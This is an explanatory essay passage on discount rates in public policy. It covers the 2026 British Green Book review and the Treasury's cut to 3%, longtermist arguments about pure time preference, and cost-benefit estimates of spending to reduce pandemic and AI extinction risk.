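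The British proposal would give projects different rates based on risk rather than subject, so a fuel saving and an averted flood with the same beta would get the same rate. By contrast, under the American practice that Arrow and co-authors criticized, EPA discounted fuel savings and climate benefits from the same year at different rates. Because they want rates to depend on risk, Freeman and Groom would also abolish Britain's special 1.5% rate for health. Analysts would convert health gains into money, let the value of health rise by about 2% a year as incomes grow, and then discount as usual. Under the old 3.5% rate, this gives almost the same result as the special rate.

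The review recommends no discount rate for benefits more than 125 years away, because errors in the rate compound. An error of a quarter of a percentage point changes a present value by about a fifth over 100 years and about two-fifths over 200. Freeman and Groom want analysts to examine a project's effects on wellbeing explicitly instead. They recommend the same approach for nuclear decommissioning and for projects large enough to alter economic growth. They also recommend that the Treasury stop asking for a second calculation with δ at zero. Analysts would instead report undiscounted benefits year by year, and ministers could then debate fairness between generations separately.

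### The Treasury's decision

The Treasury announced on 4 September 2026 that it would cut the rate from 3.5% to 3% (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026). It promised its full response for the Budget on 28 October, and on that day it updated *The Green Book* to match. John Healey, the finance minister, confirmed the 3% rate in the Budget and announced other changes to discounting. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and committed the Treasury to reviewing the rate every five years. Arrow and colleagues had wanted regular reviews to keep a published schedule consistent over time.

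The university did not list the accepted recommendations, so it is unconfirmed whether they include the new long-term rates and the social insurance rate. Readers can check the formal response in HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026). If the Treasury changed only the rate for the first thirty years, £1,000 due in 100 years is now worth £59, compared with £78 under the full proposal. For a pandemic program, the two values are £59 and £339.

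## What the argument implies for the far future and for preventing catastrophes

The 2013 *Science* article does not discuss human extinction and takes no position on δ, the rate of pure time preference. Arrow and colleagues reported in 2014 that many, though not all, of its thirteen authors would set δ at or near zero. Longtermists also favor a δ at or near zero, but their view that improving the far future is a key moral priority (or, in its strong form, the main one) depends on other premises too.

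### Whether later wellbeing should count for less

Longtermists start from impartiality, the view that curing a headache does the same good in any year. Even a small δ greatly reduces the weight given to the distant future. At the 1.5% that Nordhaus used, one death today outweighs a billion deaths 1,400 years from now. *Discounting for Public Policy*, a survey by the Oxford philosopher Greaves (2017), describes another argument, from the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century or in the next, her life would go slightly better in the next, and nobody else's life would change. A planner with a positive δ may prefer the earlier life, although it is worse for Sarah and no better for anyone else.

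Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) applies this to existential catastrophes, which destroy humanity's long-term potential. Ord accepts economic growth as a reason to discount money, but not as a reason to discount the loss of the future. Extinction would take away everything our descendants would have had, and the loss would be greater if their lives would have been richer. Ord would discount the future only for the chance that some catastrophe comes first.

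Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend the strong form of longtermism. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, set out the best-known argument: the expected number of future people is enormous, their lives will probably be good, and a future with more good lives is better. If all three claims are true, a tiny reduction in extinction risk can outweigh very large losses to people alive today.

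The third claim does not follow from setting δ to zero. Someone can believe that a child born in 2500 will matter as much as a child born today, and still see no loss if the later child is never born. Standard discounting models cannot settle whether that would be a loss, because they take the number of future people as given. An economist can therefore reject pure time preference without accepting longtermism.

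Nordhaus's case for a higher δ rests on how people behave. If the market return is 4%, consumption grows by 1.3% a year and η is 1, the Ramsey formula gives a δ of 2.7%. Keeping δ at Stern's 0.1% would require raising η to 3. Nordhaus thought Stern had replaced the public's ethics with his own, "perhaps stoking the dying embers of the British Empire". Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit had already objected in 1992, as some of EPA's panelists later did, that people who save are mostly providing for themselves. Market data also cannot resolve an older dispute about whether a democratic government acts only for present voters or is a trustee for the unborn as well.

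Kenneth Arrow had argued for a positive δ in 1999. According to Greaves, he calculated that with δ at zero, people might have to save more than two-thirds of their income for descendants richer than themselves. In a simple model where capital always earns a return *r*, the best share of income to save is (*r* − δ) / (η × *r*). With *r* at 4% and η at 1.5, that share is 67% when δ is zero and 42% when δ is 1.5%. Raising η to 3 while keeping δ at zero also lowers the share, to 33%, and some economists prefer that solution.

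Arrow also argued that morality lets people favor those close to them. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen calls this "discounting for kinship" and finds it more defensible for decisions the whole world makes together, such as climate policy, than for other decisions. But it seems a poor basis for a constant δ. Grandchildren may have a stronger claim on us than strangers do, but people forty generations away are all strangers, and it is hard to see why the fortieth generation should matter more than the fiftieth. On that reasoning, δ would fall to zero, and a populous enough far future could still outweigh the present.

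The 2013 averaging argument would help longtermists a great deal if it applied to moral views as well as to interest rates. A planner who thought 0% and 1.5% equally likely to be the right δ, and averaged the weights they imply, would give wellbeing 1,000 years away about half the weight of wellbeing today. Arrow and colleagues declined to average over values in this way. Greaves, who cites their 2014 article, objects that they gave no argument for treating moral views differently from interest rates, and notes that some philosophers handle moral uncertainty by averaging. She knew of no detailed attempt to do so for discounting.

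### How much weight a declining rate gives the far future

At a constant 4%, a benefit of $1 a year for ever is worth $25 today. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, as in the *Science* example, the same benefit is worth either $100 or about $14, for an average of about $57. Most of the increase comes from the next few centuries. The benefits between years 100 and 1,000 are worth 46 cents at 4% and $18.40 in the uncertain case, where they make up about a third of the total. Benefits after year 1,000 add about a quarter of a cent to that total.

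The far future thus gains weight without dominating, but only because the lowest possible rate is 1% and the benefit never grows. If the benefit grows by 1% a year, growth cancels discounting in the 1% case, and each further year adds about 50 cents to the total, however distant it is. The sum then has no upper limit. (Such growth could not really last, since 1% a year for 10,000 years multiplies the starting amount by more than 10^43.)

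Weitzman's 2001 schedule, which reached zero after 300 years, has a similar effect even if the benefits do not grow. Every dollar received after that point is worth about 1.7 cents today, so a dollar a year for a million years is worth more than $17,000. Governments have been more cautious, with a lowest rate of 2% in the French schedule and 1.1% in the American schedule of 2023. A declining rate makes the far future decisive only if it falls to zero or to the growth rate of the benefits, and two centuries of bond yields are not enough to determine whether it should.

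Some economists see infinite sums as a reason for a positive δ, because a planner cannot rank two futures that are both infinitely valuable. Greaves reports the economist Partha Dasgupta's reply that an arbitrarily small positive δ would solve the problem.

### Disasters with survivors, and extinction

Pindyck and Wang studied catastrophes such as another Great Depression, nuclear terrorism and a highly contagious "mega-virus". The risk of these catastrophes lowers the discount rate because they would leave survivors poorer. The reduction equals η times the yearly probability of a disaster times the average share of consumption lost. With η at 2, a probability of 2% and losses of 30% to 40%, this gives their reduction of 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points. Starting from a rate of 3.34%, that raises the present value of $1,000 due in 100 years from $35 to between $118 and $176.

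This formula approximates the effect of small losses and understates the effect of large ones. When η is 2, losing 35% of consumption multiplies the value of a dollar by 1/0.65², or about 2.4. The exact deduction for losses of that size is about 2.7 points.

The risk of extinction, by contrast, is a reason to give later benefits less weight, because nobody may be alive to enjoy them. Stern's extinction hazard of 0.1% a year implies a 90% chance that humanity survives the next century and a 37% chance that it survives the next thousand years. Adding 0.1 percentage points to the discount rate makes sense for a bridge, because a bridge would be useless after extinction and does nothing to prevent it.

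The same method fails for a project that reduces the hazard. An analyst who discounts at 0.1% both with the project and without it gives no value to the reduction. The analyst should instead compare the two futures directly. If the hazard stays at 0.1%, humanity will last another 1,000 years on average. Suppose a program cuts the hazard to 0.09% for one century before it returns to 0.1%. The chance of surviving the century rises from 90.5% to 91.4%, and the expected future grows by 9.6 years, of which only half a year falls within the century. A planner who also discounts wellbeing at 1.5% a year would value the gain at 0.3 years of present wellbeing, so the disputed choice of δ changes the answer thirtyfold.

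The philosopher David Thorstad has pointed out that gains like these are modest by longtermist standards, and that a more dangerous world does not make them larger. Ord puts existential risk over the next century at about one in six. If the risk stayed that high forever, humanity could expect about 550 more years. Cutting it by a tenth for one century would then add 9.2 years, slightly less than at Stern's lower hazard. Cutting it by one percentage point would add about 5.5 years, compared with 10 at Stern's hazard. Stressing how dangerous the coming centuries are therefore weakens the claim that averting one catastrophe secures an immensely long future.

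Longtermists usually reply that we live in a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall. If the hazard drops to 0.001% a year after this century, the same cut from 0.1% to 0.09% adds about 910 years instead of 9.6. A drop to 0.05% would only double the 9.6 years. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell offer an economic reason to expect a drop. As the Stanford economist Jones (2025) summarizes it in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a society may be advanced enough to face great risks before it can afford to spend enough on reducing them. Thorstad answers that the drop has to be steep and permanent, which needs its own evidence.

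Nobody knows the future hazard, so the reasoning of the 2013 article does apply here. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1% a year for ever, the expected length of the future is 550 years, three times the 182 years implied by the average hazard of 0.55%. Even a 1% chance of a lasting hazard of 0.001% adds 1,000 years to the expected length. This seems to me the most useful idea longtermists can take from the article, although the article applies it only to interest rates. It also makes their conclusion depend on a small probability that no data can estimate precisely.

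### Why discounting suits small projects

Analysts use a discount rate to work out what an extra dollar is worth if the economy follows a particular path. This works for a new road, which barely affects that path. But no single rate gives the right answer for a policy that determines whether civilization collapses, because the policy changes the path completely.

Suppose a disaster would destroy 90% of one year's consumption, and η is 2. The loss is 0.9 years of consumption if every lost dollar is valued as in a normal year. It is 90 years if every lost dollar is valued as it would be after the disaster, when a dollar is worth 100 times as much. The actual loss of wellbeing equals nine years of normal consumption, because each successive dollar lost is worth more than the last.

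Greaves therefore considers the standard method appropriate for a single government department's decisions but of limited use for deciding how much the whole world should cut emissions. Even for that decision, she adds, it can often show whether a given plan does too much or too little. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, is more critical, calling the use of a social discount rate to assess climate policy "unhelpful and misleading".

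In 2009, Weitzman described an extreme version of the problem, which he called the dismal theorem. If people lose 99% of their consumption and η is 2, a dollar becomes 10,000 times as valuable to them. If the probability of larger losses falls more slowly than the value of a dollar rises, the average value of a guaranteed future dollar is infinite, and people today should apparently give up almost everything to provide one. He showed that this can happen when people must judge the range of possible outcomes from limited data.

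Weitzman did not recommend unlimited sacrifice. An extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, but the analyst has to cap that value somewhere, and he argued that the result of a cost-benefit analysis may depend mostly on where. Critics, including Nordhaus, replied that his dismal theorem holds only under special assumptions about the probability of extreme losses and the value of a dollar to people who have almost nothing. The theorem also applies only to catastrophes that leave survivors. An extra dollar is worth nothing once everyone is dead, so valuing the prevention of extinction requires putting a value on the lives themselves.

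In 2015, Ian Martin and Pindyck found a further difficulty when there are several catastrophes to avert. A society might be willing to give up 30% of its income to avert any one of four catastrophes, but it cannot give up 120% to avert all four. Paying to avert one leaves people poorer and makes the next harder to afford. They proved that it can be wrong to avert every catastrophe even if averting each one, taken alone, is worth more than it costs.

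### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Shulman and Thornley argue that the deaths catastrophes could cause in the near future give governments good reason to spend much more on preventing them, even if future generations count for nothing. They think the longtermist argument goes too far, because it would justify sacrifices too extreme for voters to accept in return for minute reductions in risk.

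They propose a package of measures for the United States, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety, at a cost of less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume the package would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Under assumptions they consider more realistic (a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

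The discount rate has little influence here because the benefits come so soon. Lowering it from 7% to 3% raises the benefit by 46%, and even the 1.5% rate that the British review proposed for pandemic preparedness would raise the benefit only from $646 billion to about $1.1 trillion. The assumed reduction in risk matters far more. The package breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction of 0.1 points, which they support mainly by saying that it is a low bar, not with evidence on what the measures would achieve.

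Their case for pandemic spending is firmer. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that severe have occurred roughly once a century, so the measures would have to prevent one in five for that reduction.

Jones makes a similar calculation for the risk that AI causes human extinction. In his baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, and spending could eliminate at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. With lives valued at $10 million each, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for the ten years. Across ten million simulations with other values, the best level averages 8.1%, but in a third of them it is zero, because the risk is too small or the spending too ineffective.

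Jones discounts future wellbeing at 1% a year and gives future generations no weight. The discount rate matters little because the value of the lives at stake comes from the $10 million figure. Raising the rate to 3% would reduce a benefit ten years away by 18%. Including future generations matters more. If Jones counts as many future people as are alive now, recommended spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. The weakest input is the effectiveness of the spending, which nobody has measured. "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is", Jones told Gilson (2026), but he was sure that it is far above what anyone spends now.

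Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a comparable figure in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), using a discount rate of 3%. Even with some of the lowest estimates of the danger from AI, their planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. That figure assumes the danger is eliminated completely, which no known program offers.

In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly more but doubts that it values extinction as the sum of individual deaths. Her evidence is American spending on asteroid defense. She estimates that about $3 billion reduced the chance of a collision that would wipe out the US population by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years, or about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of Jones's comparable figure. Chevalier recognizes that the low spending may reflect poor public understanding of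 small risks more than a considered judgment. It is therefore weak evidence of what governments ought to spend.

Her other objection is that a country that reduces a worldwide risk bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone, so each country has an incentive to leave the work to others. Shulman and Thornley note that a $1 trillion program to lower the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries. Chevalier finds that Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defense as the United States, and that other countries spend almost nothing.
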